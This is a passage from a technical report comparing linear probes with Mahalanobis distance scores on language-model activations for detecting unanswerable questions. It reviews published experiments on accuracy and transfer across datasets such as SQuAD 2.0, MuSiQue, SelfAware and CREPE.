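With the earlier cutoff of 6, the distance score accepts (2, 0) and flags the other three. The probe gives the same results for (2, 0) and (0, 2), but it classifies (0, −2) as almost certainly answerable, even though few training prompts of either group would be near it. That point is as far from the answerable mean as (0, 2), but on the side away from the unanswerable prompts.

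*ALIEN* (Zabolotnyi, Makarov et al., 2025), a paper on detecting misclassified text, points out that taking the smallest Mahalanobis distance to several class means is very close to using a linear layer. This is true for comparing classes, but the smallest distance still contains the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which makes the score rise for inputs far from every class.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Some papers use "distance" for something else, namely how far an activation is from the probe's decision boundary. The boundary is the set of points where wᵀh + b = 0, and the distance to it is

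d(h) = |wᵀh + b| / ‖w‖

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) use a question's distance from a probe's boundary as a measure of confidence. They trained the probe to separate questions that a model had answered correctly from those it had got wrong, so their labels mark correctness rather than answerability. They then took another set of questions, kept the 25% farthest from the boundary, and used those to train the model to answer or to reply "I don't know".

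The distance to the boundary doesn't measure familiarity. In the table, (21, −2) is on the boundary but far from both groups. The unfamiliar prompt at (0, −2) is 2.6 units from the boundary, while (0, 2) is 1.4 units from it. A large distance to the boundary is therefore a sign of confidence only for prompts that resemble the training data.

### An example in 4,096 dimensions

The two methods differ much more on real activations because these have thousands of dimensions. Llama-3-8B's activations, for example, have 4,096. Suppose we whiten them so that the activations for answerable prompts have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and suppose these activations are also Gaussian. A prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of its 4,096 squared coordinates, which for answerable prompts has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90.

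Suppose the unanswerable prompts have the same spread as the answerable ones, but their mean lies 4 standard deviations away along one direction. A probe that uses this direction scores each prompt by a single coordinate. The difference between a random unanswerable score and a random answerable one has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

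The same displacement adds only 4² = 16 to the average squared distance. The difference between two random prompts' squared distances has a standard deviation of about 128, so the AUROC of the distance score is about Φ(16/128), or 0.55. In unsquared terms, a typical answerable prompt is 64.0 units from the mean and a typical unanswerable one is 64.1. The other 4,095 coordinates contribute nothing but noise. For a displacement of δ in d dimensions, the AUROC is approximately

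Φ(δ² / √(4d + 4δ²))

With only 100 dimensions, including the informative one, the same displacement would give an AUROC of about 0.77. But choosing dimensions because they separate unanswerable prompts from answerable ones would require labels.

Suppose the training data contained only unanswerable questions with missing information, and a new kind appears, such as questions about invented animals. The mean of the new kind lies 20 standard deviations from the answerable mean, in a direction perpendicular to the probe's. Along the probe's direction, these prompts look just like answerable ones, so the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. Their squared distance is higher by 400 on average, and the distance score's AUROC reaches about 0.999.

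But if the publisher adds articles on a new topic, answerable questions about them might lie just as far away in another perpendicular direction. The table compares each group with familiar answerable prompts, using a distance cutoff that 95% of those prompts stay below.

| Group | Displacement | AUROC of probe | AUROC of distance score | Share flagged by distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, kind used in training | 4, along the probe's direction | 0.998 | 0.55 | 7% |
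| Unanswerable, new kind | 20, perpendicular | 0.5 | 0.999 | 99% |
| Answerable, new topic | 20, perpendicular | 0.5 | 0.999 | 99% |

In the last row, a high AUROC is bad because it means the score would trigger abstention on answerable prompts just because their topic is new. The probe's 0.5 is harmless because it scores these prompts like other answerable ones. If the data contain both the new kind of unanswerable prompt and answerable prompts on the new topic, the distance score separates them no better than chance.

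The displacement of 20 is an assumption. If the new kind lay only 4 standard deviations away in a perpendicular direction, both methods would fail, with an AUROC of 0.5 for the probe and 0.55 for the distance score. The distance score needs a displacement of about 13 to reach 0.9.

*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) gives some evidence that changes of task can produce large distances. Du measured the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between vectors, from prompts' activations to the mean of answerable prompts. For maths, the average distance was about 1.05 for unanswerable prompts and 0.66 for answerable ones. In a separate experiment with two of the models, the mean of factual prompts was about 1.84 from the mean of maths prompts. A question about the capital of France would therefore probably be farther from the mean of a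 maths reference set than an impossible calculation would be. However, Du first subtracted the overall mean of all prompts, which pushes the groups towards opposite sides, so 1.84 probably exaggerates the gap.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes Gaussian activations and a known mean and covariance. In practice, the publisher would have to estimate the covariance matrix. With 10,000 reference prompts in 4,096 dimensions, errors in the estimate would lower the distance score's AUROC from 0.55 to about 0.54 for the familiar kind, and from 0.999 to about 0.99 for the new kind.

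Departures from the Gaussian shape could matter more. If the overall size of the deviation varied by 5% from prompt to prompt, with all directions scaled together, the squared distances of answerable prompts would have a standard deviation of about 420 instead of 90. The AUROC for the new kind would then fall from 0.999 to about 0.75, but the probe's result would hardly change because it uses only one coordinate. Real activations may also have clusters or a different covariance in each group. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the best boundary is curved.

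The example also assumes that the probe already has the right direction, but a real probe has to learn it from a limited number of labelled prompts.

### More dimensions than examples

The publisher's 1,600 labelled prompts are fewer than the model's 4,096 dimensions. Lavi and colleagues trained a logistic regression for comparison on 2,000 examples, which is also fewer than Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned anything about answerability.

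Many directions separate the training data perfectly, and they can give different results on new prompts. Without a penalty on the weights, the training loss has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the probe approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest training prompts as far from the boundary as possible. These closest prompts may be unusual for reasons unrelated to answerability.

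Fisher's direction has a related problem. With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix can't be inverted without adding a small constant to every variance. The result then relies heavily on the directions where the estimated variance was zero. Training prompts in the same group all have the same score along each of these directions, but the scores of new prompts will vary.

Using the difference in means avoids estimating a covariance matrix, but the estimated direction still picks up noise from every dimension. In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose the publisher estimates the direction from 50 prompts of each kind. The true difference has a squared length of 16, and sampling error adds about 164. The estimated direction separates the training prompts almost perfectly, but its AUROC on new prompts from the same source is only about 0.80. With 800 prompts of each kind, the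 AUROC rises to about 0.99.

Regularisation can work well despite the number of dimensions. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used pairs of examples to study hallucination detection, not unanswerable prompts. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or outperformed twelve more complex designs. When they removed the direction between the two means from the activations, detection fell to chance. They attribute much of the apparent advantage of complex probes to the difficulty of estimating covariance in high dimensions.

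More data reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove incidental cues that correlate with the label throughout the training set. Suppose the unanswerable questions in the 4,096-dimensional example also tend to be longer, which moves their mean by 8 standard deviations along a second direction. Even with unlimited data, the probe would give length twice as much weight as answerability, because length separates the training groups better. Its AUROC would be almost 1 on data from the same source. It would fall to about 0.90 on new data where length was unrelated to the label, and to almost 0 where the answerable questions were longer by the same amount.

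Matched pairs can remove cues of this kind. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* uses 800 pairs of maths questions in 16 categories, and Du changes one element of each answerable prompt to make it unanswerable. But matching doesn't determine which prompts should be labelled unanswerable. Du counts 0⁰ and "the largest prime" as unanswerable, while *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* excludes both on the grounds that standard conventions make them answerable. Probes trained on the two sets would learn somewhat different boundaries, even with perfect matching.

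A probe can also avoid some incidental cues by using fewer dimensions. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes activations by their principal components, the directions in which the training data varies most. Using 8 to 15 components chosen by a search, a probe trained to detect deception on one dataset did nearly as well on a second dataset as a probe trained on the second. The search used labels from the second dataset, and the publisher wouldn't have such labels for a new kind of unanswerable question. Without those labels, a language model asked to judge which components were likely to carry over picked only some of the components the search had chosen.

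## Which works better when test prompts resemble the training prompts?

In the 4,096-dimensional example, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for the familiar kind of unanswerable prompt, and the distance score had 0.55. Experiments with real models also favour probes when the test and training data come from the same source, but the evidence is indirect. Studies that score the same answerable and unanswerable prompts with both methods are hard to find, so the comparison relies on separate experiments with different targets. The probe experiments test detection of unanswerable questions, while the main distance experiments test detection of wrong, unsupported or low-quality responses.

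### Probes for questions that a passage doesn't answer

In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on Flan-T5-XXL, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, three older models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. They used three datasets that pair each question with a passage: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To make a Google search unanswerable, they paired it with the paragraph from the retrieved article that was closest in meaning to the question without containing the answer. They filled the gaps in MuSiQue's unanswerable questions in a similar way. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by noticing that the passage was off-topic.

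They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100, with ranges covering the three models. The "hint" is an instruction on what to reply if the passage doesn't answer the question.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
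|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |
| Probe on input embeddings | 39.4–48.4 | 23.0–42.2 | 15.1–47.4 |
| Probe on last-layer activations | 82.8–90.4 | 85.5–87.3 | 75.5–78.3 |
| Model's own abstention, no hint | 37.3–46.3 | 5.7–21.8 | 6.8–17.1 |
| Model's own abstention, with hint | 85.4–92.3 | 83.9–85.6 | 54.1–74.7 |

The top row, calculated from the test set sizes, is needed because F1 depends on how common unanswerable questions are. In the Natural Questions test set, 7,719 of the 11,208 questions are unanswerable, so a detector that flags everything scores 81.6. The probes' scores of 85.5 to 87.3 are a much smaller improvement over that baseline than similar scores on SQuAD 2.0, where about half the questions are unanswerable. A probe with precision and recall of 0.87 on Natural Questions would wrongly flag 29% of the answerable questions, compared with 10%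 for a probe with both at 0.90 on SQuAD 2.0.

The poor results with input embeddings show that the last-layer probes rely on something the model computed from the prompt, but that may not be answerability. The input embedding identifies only the first token of the response, so this control can't rule out that the probes use the wording or length of the question. A classifier trained on the text of the questions and passages would be a stricter control.

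Without the hint, the probes were far better than the models' own abstention, so they must have caught many questions that the model went on to answer. With the hint, the difference mostly disappeared. On SQuAD 2.0, all three models then did slightly better than their probes, so adding one instruction to the prompt worked as well as training a probe on 800 labelled examples. However, the hint also lowered F1 for the answers to answerable questions by 8.3% on average. The probes kept a clear advantage on MuSiQue, where OPT-IML's own abstention scored 54.1 with the hint and a probe trained with the same prompt scored 84.9.

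Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probe finds. They altered Flan-UL2's activations at the start of the response so that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them. On SQuAD 2.0, the model's F1 score for abstaining fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions it answered exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the alteration affected more than abstention.

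### A probe at 97.4% and a model that rarely abstains

A later experiment found a larger gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 3,369 questions of SelfAware, which come without passages. The experiment trained a logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty for each of the model's 32 layers, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the questions served once as test data for a probe trained on the rest.

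The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 97.4% at layer 15. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a detector that gives every question the same label scores 50%. The model itself abstained on only 252 of the 1,032 unanswerable questions, or 24.4%.

The model also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), so its abstentions detected unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of about 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. Some of the 641 abstentions may have been sensible, because the answerable questions in SelfAware are mostly trivia and an 8-billion-parameter model can't answer all of them correctly. They still count as errors here because the questions are answerable. The counts are approximate because a smaller language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, labeled which responses were abstentions, and the experimenters checked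 only 15 of its labels by hand.

SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so the probe may only be separating speculative questions from trivia. Cross-validation can't expose this problem, because every fold draws on the same sources. The 97.4% therefore measures how well a probe recognises SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which may be enough for an engineer who expects exactly such questions. It doesn't establish that Llama 3.1 8B recognises unanswerable questions and answers them anyway.

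In this experiment, the unanswerable questions that the model answered had activations farther from those of answerable questions, on average, than the ones on which it abstained. The experimenters projected the activations onto the difference-in-means direction, with answerable questions on the positive side. The unanswerable questions that the model answered had an average score of −1.82, compared with −1.47 for those on which it abstained. Both groups had standard deviations above 1, so they overlapped heavily, but the questions it answered were not concentrated near the boundary.

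Slobodkin and colleagues saw a different pattern in their three-dimensional plots. The unanswerable questions that a model answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it declined to answer. The choice of activation may explain the difference. Their probes used the last layer at the start of the response, where the activation largely determines the next word, so questions that the model answers should look more alike there, whether or not they are answerable. The layer 15 activation at the end of the prompt affects word choice less directly.

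The probe is useful as a detector because it can flag questions that the model would still answer. A system that acts on the probe's score can then withhold those answers.

### Distance scores for generated responses

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, including Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance. Most of the others use the probabilities of the words in a response or check whether ten sampled responses agree. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, and there were four tasks:

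- RAGTruth, where a response fails if it contains a claim that the supplied text doesn't support
- short factual questions based on Wikipedia, where a response fails if it is wrong
- long answers, which fail if they contain too few claims supported by Wikipedia, or too many unsupported ones
- the nonexistent-entity questions of *HalluLens*, where a response fails if it accepts that the entity exists

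For each task, the distance scores were fitted on 1,000 examples and tested on about 2,000 more from the same task, so this was an in-distribution test. Each response was represented by the average of its tokens' activations.

Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each ranked among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Averaged over the three models, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 0.27 for unsupported claims, 0.50 for wrong short answers, 0.40 for poor long answers and 0.35 for accepting a nonexistent entity. A much simpler score, the improbability of the response according to the model, had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.71, 0.56 and 0.67 on the same tasks, in the same order. Agnimo and colleagues advise against using distance scores by default without first checking them on the relevant dataset.

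The nonexistent-entity task is the closest of the four to detecting unanswerable prompts. The table shows the results for each model.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that accepted the entity | 94% | 96% | 83% |
| AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| AUROC of response improbability | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
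| AUROC of response length | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Every prompt in this test was unanswerable. The positive cases are responses that went along with the invented entity, and the negative cases are responses that rejected it. The AUROC therefore measures whether fabricated descriptions have more unusual activations than abstentions do, not whether a distance score can tell a question about *Penapis lusitanica* from a question about a real animal. For Llama 2 7B, the abstention had the more unusual activations in about 82% of pairs.

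The reference set probably explains much of this. If Mistral 7B failed as often on the 1,000 fitting prompts as on the test prompts, about 94% of its reference responses were fabrications, meaning they described something that doesn't exist. The reference mean would then lie only 6% of the way from the mean of the fabrications to the mean of the abstentions. Abstentions would generally be farther from the reference mean than fabrications, so a user who treated large distances as suspicious would discard the abstentions first, although they are the good responses.

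Reversing the score would raise Llama 2 7B's 0.18 to 0.82 but lower Llama 2 13B's 0.60 to 0.40. Without labelled responses, nobody could know which model needed the reversal. The composition of the reference set doesn't predict this either, because most of Llama 2 13B's responses were also fabrications.

Response length may distort the score too. Averaging a model's token activations over a long response partly cancels their random variation, so long responses tend to lie closer to the reference mean. On RAGTruth, long responses also contain more unsupported claims. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with such a claim rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.23, close to the 0.25 that reversing the length ranking would give. But length does not explain the distance score's results on the same model's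 responses about nonexistent entities. Length predicted failure even better on that task, with an AUROC of 0.87, yet the distance score's AUROC was above 0.5.

The small reference set also puts the distance scores at a disadvantage. Activations have 4,096 dimensions in the two smaller models and 5,120 in Llama 2 13B, so 1,000 averaged responses are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix unless the software corrects for it. Agnimo and colleagues mention the training data, the layer and the handling of dimensions as possible influences. Their results are strong evidence against this common way of computing the scores, but the scores might do better with a larger and cleaner reference set.

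### Scoring whole responses or single tokens

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested some of these choices with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets covering summarisation, reading comprehension, factual questions, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. The target was again the quality of the response, measured by its accuracy or its agreement with a reference text.

Mahalanobis distance and its relative version usually had a PRR near or below zero when computed from activations averaged over the whole response, so rejecting the responses with the largest distances was usually no better than rejecting responses at random. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, but even there both distances did worse than the probability of the response, which had a PRR of 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B. Computing the distances from an earlier layer didn't help.

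Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results when they computed a distance for each token and averaged the distances. This token-level score beat the whole-response score on every dataset except SamSum, a collection of chat conversations to summarise, where all the methods did about equally well. The token-level score usually worked best in the middle layers.

The 4,096-dimensional example suggests why the order of averaging matters. Suppose a response has 50 tokens with independent activations, and one token, perhaps an invented name, is displaced by 20 standard deviations. The displacement adds about 8 to the squared distance whether one averages the activations and computes a single whole-response distance, or computes 50 token-level distances and averages them. But the average of 50 distances has about one-seventh the random variation of a single distance, so the AUROC for separating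 such responses from ordinary ones would be about 0.67 with token-level distances and 0.53 with whole-response distances. Neighbouring tokens in real text are far from independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

Token-level scoring also provides more data for fitting the covariance matrix. With 2,000 training responses of 50 tokens each, it would use 100,000 activations instead of 2,000.

Token-level scores also improved when the reference set contained only good responses. This raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets, MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). With an unfiltered reference set for these questions, a response that repeats a misconception would score as normal.

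The grades used for filtering can also be used to train a classifier. Vazhentsev and colleagues included one in their comparison, SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes the model's middle-layer activations as input. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, SAPLMA's PRR for Llama 3.1 8B was positive on all eleven datasets, ranging from 0.08 on CoQA, a conversational reading test, to 0.60 on GSM8k.

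This is the closest to a direct comparison, because SAPLMA and the whole-response distances were tested on the same responses from the same model. SAPLMA, which was trained on labels, did better than chance on every dataset, while the distances mostly didn't. But SAPLMA isn't a linear probe, and it was trained to predict answer quality rather than answerability. It also did worse on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, than the probability of the response, which needs no training (a PRR of 0.52 versus 0.69). Vazhentsev and colleagues also turned the distances into a supervised method by training a regression on them.

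### From responses to prompts

Both distance studies scored responses, so they are only indirect evidence about a detector that scores prompts. Some of the causes of failure would matter less for prompts. The publisher's 10,000 past questions include 800 that the articles don't answer, so 8% of the reference set wouldn't belong there, compared with perhaps 83% to 96% in the nonexistent-entity task. An answerable question also still belongs in the reference set when the model gets it wrong. A score computed from only the last token of the prompt avoids the effect of averaging over responses of different lengths.

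The other difficulty is that wrong answers can look as typical as right ones, and the same may be true of prompts. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 stay on the passage's topic, so they may look as familiar as the answerable ones. A prompt with an invented name may be easier for a distance score to detect. Du's unanswerable maths prompts were farther from the answerable mean on average, which also suggests that distance can provide some information about whether a prompt is answerable.

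Even when a distance score picks up some signal, irrelevant dimensions add noise to it. A probe can learn from labels to ignore those dimensions. With enough labelled prompts, it therefore has an advantage on prompts like those it was trained on, even if the distance score uses a cleaner reference set.

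## Does a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question recognise another?

The publisher trained its probe on questions that its articles don't answer. Readers will also ask about animals that don't exist, how power plants store current, and whether we are alone in the universe. In experiments, probes usually work on other datasets with the same kind of unanswerable question. On other kinds, their performance ranges from nearly as good as on the training data to no better than chance.

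### Between datasets with passages

Slobodkin and colleagues tested each of their last-layer probes on the two passage datasets it hadn't seen in training. F1 fell but stayed well above that of the input-embedding probes, which the researchers take as a sign of an abstract answerability signal that doesn't depend on the dataset. But the input-embedding probes are a weak baseline, because they scored only 15 to 48 even on the datasets they were trained on, while flagging every question as unanswerable scores 57 to 82. A probe could therefore beat them without being useful.

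Lavi and colleagues ran a fuller comparison with four datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted a logistic regression classifier and a difference-in-means direction to each dataset, then tested both on all four datasets without adjusting the thresholds. For Llama, the table shows recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions caught. The classifier's result comes first in each cell and the direction's second.

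| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81 / 80 | 53 / 91 | 85 / 85 | 96 / 98 |
| RepLiQA | 37 / 73 | 98 / 96 | 65 / 84 | 60 / 97 |
| Natural Questions | 56 / 69 | 84 / 85 | 84 / 80 | 86 / 96 |
| MuSiQue | 11 / 19 | 18 / 37 | 21 / 28 | 86 / 78 |

Averaged over both models, recall on unseen datasets fell by 30.2 percentage points for the classifier and 7.4 for the direction (although the individual results for the direction average to a fall closer to 8). High accuracy on the training dataset did not guarantee good transfer. The classifier trained on RepLiQA detected 98% of the unanswerable questions in that dataset, but only 37% of those in SQuAD 2.0.

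The direction could also outperform the model's own abstention on a new dataset. Llama and Gemma abstained on only 42% and 33% of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions, even when instructed to reply "unanswerable". Directions fitted on SQuAD 2.0 caught 91% of these questions in Llama and 95% in Gemma, and wrongly flagged 7% and 19% of the answerable ones.

Recall does not count such false alarms, so it exaggerates the difference between the two methods. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unanswerable and answerable questions, does count them. By this measure, the classifier lost about 20 points on unseen datasets and the direction lost about 12. The classifier started higher, so the two ended up close together, at about 67 for the classifier and 71 for the direction. In one of the two statistical tests that Lavi and colleagues ran, the direction was significantly more accurate in 7 of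 the 12 transfers for each model.

MuSiQue accounts for much of this. On the other three test datasets, the direction's macro-F1 was 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the classifier's, but on MuSiQue it was 8.4 to 12.2 points lower. The direction's recall on MuSiQue was high only because it flagged most questions, answerable or not. For example, the direction fitted on RepLiQA caught 97% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions in Llama, but it also flagged 79% of the answerable ones. The classifier trained on RepLiQA caught 60% of the unanswerable questions but, judging by its macro-F1, flagged only about 22% of the answerable ones.

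MuSiQue prompts evidently get higher scores whether or not they are answerable, perhaps because their questions require combining several paragraphs. This also explains the bottom row of the table: a threshold set on MuSiQue is too high for the other datasets, so it misses most of their unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues recovered much of this loss by resetting the threshold for each test dataset, so the direction itself still separated answerable from unanswerable questions.

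### Why did the classifier transfer less well?

The classifier did worse than the direction on most of the new datasets. Both used the same labels, so supervision alone can't explain the difference, but the way each method uses the labels might. In Llama, the classifier has more weights than training examples, so it can easily pick up incidental cues. The direction depends only on the two group means, and Lavi and colleagues selected it by its effect on abstention.

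The choice of layer may also matter. The direction comes from a layer near the middle of each model. Lavi and colleagues don't state which layer their classifier reads, but they took the method from Slobodkin and colleagues, who used the last one. If Lavi and colleagues did the same, the experiment compares a middle-layer direction with a last-layer classifier. The last layer's activation largely determines the first word of the response, which may change between datasets for reasons unrelated to answerability. Testing both methods at the same layer would show how much of the gap is due to the choice of layer.

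Logistic regression can transfer well between these datasets. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained logistic regression probes on six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 reached 0.84 to 0.90 on MuSiQue, and those trained on MuSiQue reached 0.77 to 0.90 on SQuAD 2.0. In their version of MuSiQue, every question appears once with all the paragraphs it needs and once with one of them replaced by a similar but unhelpful paragraph. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48 on it, so the probes were not relying on vocabulary. These results suggest that a poorly placed threshold also caused part of the classifier's failure in the bottom row of the table, although the models and layers were different.

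Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. Lavi and colleagues read 100 questions that the direction misclassified, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions. They judged that the direction was wrong in 53 cases and the label was wrong in 26. For example, Natural Questions pairs "Where is the ileum located in the body?" with a passage that calls the ileum the final part of the small intestine, but labels the question unanswerable. In another 12 cases, the answer was in the passage but not clearly connected to the question. If two datasets use different standards for answerability, they will label some questions differently, and no detector can match both sets of labels.

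### Equations, celebrities and yes/no questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested probes on data that differed more from the training data. They trained linear probes on 2,000 balanced examples from SQuAD 2.0, using Gemma 2's activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes reached 85–90% accuracy on held-out SQuAD questions. The table gives examples from the four other datasets used to test them.

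| Dataset | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| IDK, short passages in the style of SQuAD | Where the deaths are, with a report of 16 deaths in Singapore | Where the arrest was, with a report that mentions no place |
| Equations | n / v, given n = 53 and v = 90 | n × t, given n = 17 and u = 38 |
| Celebrities | The age of Gerard Butler, after a remark that he is a great actor | The age of Tania Scott, after the same remark |
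| BoolQ, yes/no questions | Whether season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* is the last, with a passage on its renewal for a fifteenth | A question combined with the passage from a similar question |

At layer 31, the probe did well on the equations and poorly on the celebrities. At layer 20, it did considerably worse on the equations, and its results on the celebrities were again the worst of all the datasets. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, so the choice of training sample probably doesn't explain the poor results.

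The celebrity test may be an unfair test of the probe. The remark about Gerard Butler doesn't give his age, so both questions in the celebrity row are unanswerable by SQuAD 2.0's rule, and a probe that had learned the rule perfectly would have an accuracy of 50%. The two questions differ only in whether the model has information about the person. The equations fit the SQuAD rule much better, because the needed value is either in the prompt or missing from it. The results therefore show that a probe can detect that the prompt lacks information without detecting that the model has no information about a person, even though both are reasons to abstain.

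Heindrich and colleagues also looked for features that indicate answerability in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few of many learned components (here 131,000). The best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for the probe. Some transferred well to IDK, and a few to the celebrities, but they did badly on the yes/no questions. Layer 20 did have good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they weren't the ones selected on SQuAD. Combining several of the features selected on SQuAD improved accuracy there but not on the other datasets.

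When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead, results on the other datasets were considerably worse. They point out that BoolQ's unanswerable examples are all made by combining questions and passages from similar items. A probe can detect such examples from a slight mismatch in topic between the question and the passage. This doesn't help with SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions stay on the passage's topic. The publisher would face the same problem if it created training examples by shuffling past questions among its articles, which is much cheaper than paying someone to find real unanswerable ones.

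### SelfAware, false premises and invented countries

Lavi and colleagues also applied their four passage-based directions to questions without passages, which differ in why they are unanswerable as well as in format. SelfAware contains speculative and subjective questions, and CREPE contains questions with false premises. With the original thresholds, F1 was 46–57 on SelfAware and 36–46 on CREPE. With new thresholds, it rose to 71–79 and 59–62, respectively. The directions transfer to SelfAware to some extent, but it is harder to conclude this for CREPE without knowing the F1 of a detector that flags every question.

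Wagner trained separate probes on SelfAware and CREPE for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and compared them with a classifier that uses only the words of the question. The table gives AUROCs, with ranges across the five models.

| | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-in-means direction | not reported | 0.74–0.78 |
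| Logistic regression probe trained on SelfAware | 0.97–0.99 | 0.65–0.70 |

The near-perfect results on SelfAware are weak evidence that the probe detects answerability, because vocabulary alone accounts for most of that performance. In CREPE, both groups of questions come from the same Reddit forum, so word counts help much less, and the probe's AUROC falls to around 0.7. The probe still beats word counts in every model, which suggests that the activations contain some information about false premises. The simpler difference-in-means direction outperforms logistic regression in all five models, even though both were trained and tested on CREPE. Logistic regression's disadvantage in Lavi and colleagues' experiment may therefore not be specific to transfer.

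Even an AUROC of about 0.7 can be useful. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering, and it challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions. When Wagner used a probe trained on other CREPE questions to choose which 35% of the questions got this instruction, the model challenged 42% of false premises and only 14% of sound questions. When the 35% were chosen at random, it challenged 26% of false premises and 20% of sound questions.

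In the last row of the table, a probe trained on SelfAware does almost as well on CREPE as a logistic regression probe trained on CREPE, and Wagner concludes that the two datasets share an answerability direction. However, the transferred probe scores 0.07 to 0.11 lower than the difference-in-means direction. Wagner doesn't report how well a word-count classifier trained on SelfAware would do on CREPE. The probe's advantage would be fairly small if that classifier reached 0.59, while a score of 0.5 could rule out vocabulary as the shared signal.

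Wagner also tested probes on pairs of questions about invented and prominent real countries, differing only in the country's name. These questions have little in common with SelfAware's philosophical ones. A probe trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of 0.76 on the country questions, while a probe trained on the country questions had an AUROC of 0.64 on SelfAware. Wagner ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B.

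The country test makes it unlikely that the SelfAware probe detects only philosophical vocabulary, but the probe may be responding to the unfamiliarity of the invented names. A measure based on the probabilities of the words in the model's answers separated the invented countries from the real ones better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.90. On CREPE, the same kind of measure scored only 0.49 to 0.58, because the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. A detector that works on invented names may therefore fail on false premises expressed in ordinary words.

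### Does the probe only recognise hard questions?

A probe might appear to transfer because it detects something broader than unanswerability, such as questions the model is likely to get wrong. Wagner tested this on SelfAware by splitting the answerable questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong. A high probe score here means answerable. In Gemma 2 2B, the average standardised score was 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. In all five models, the gap between right and wrong answers was at most 0.12, while the gap between wrong answers and unanswerable questions was at least 1.67.

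The training labels might have produced this pattern, because they put right and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore trained new probes without the questions the models got wrong. These probes still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. The activations did contain information about correctness, especially in the larger models. Probes trained to predict correctness reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in the three models with at least 7 billion parameters.

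However, SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a probe that recognised only the source would also group wrong answers with right ones. CREPE would be a better test, but its questions need long explanations, which Wagner couldn't automatically mark as right or wrong. The result shows that the SelfAware probe isn't a general detector of hard questions, but not whether it detects answerability or the source of the question.

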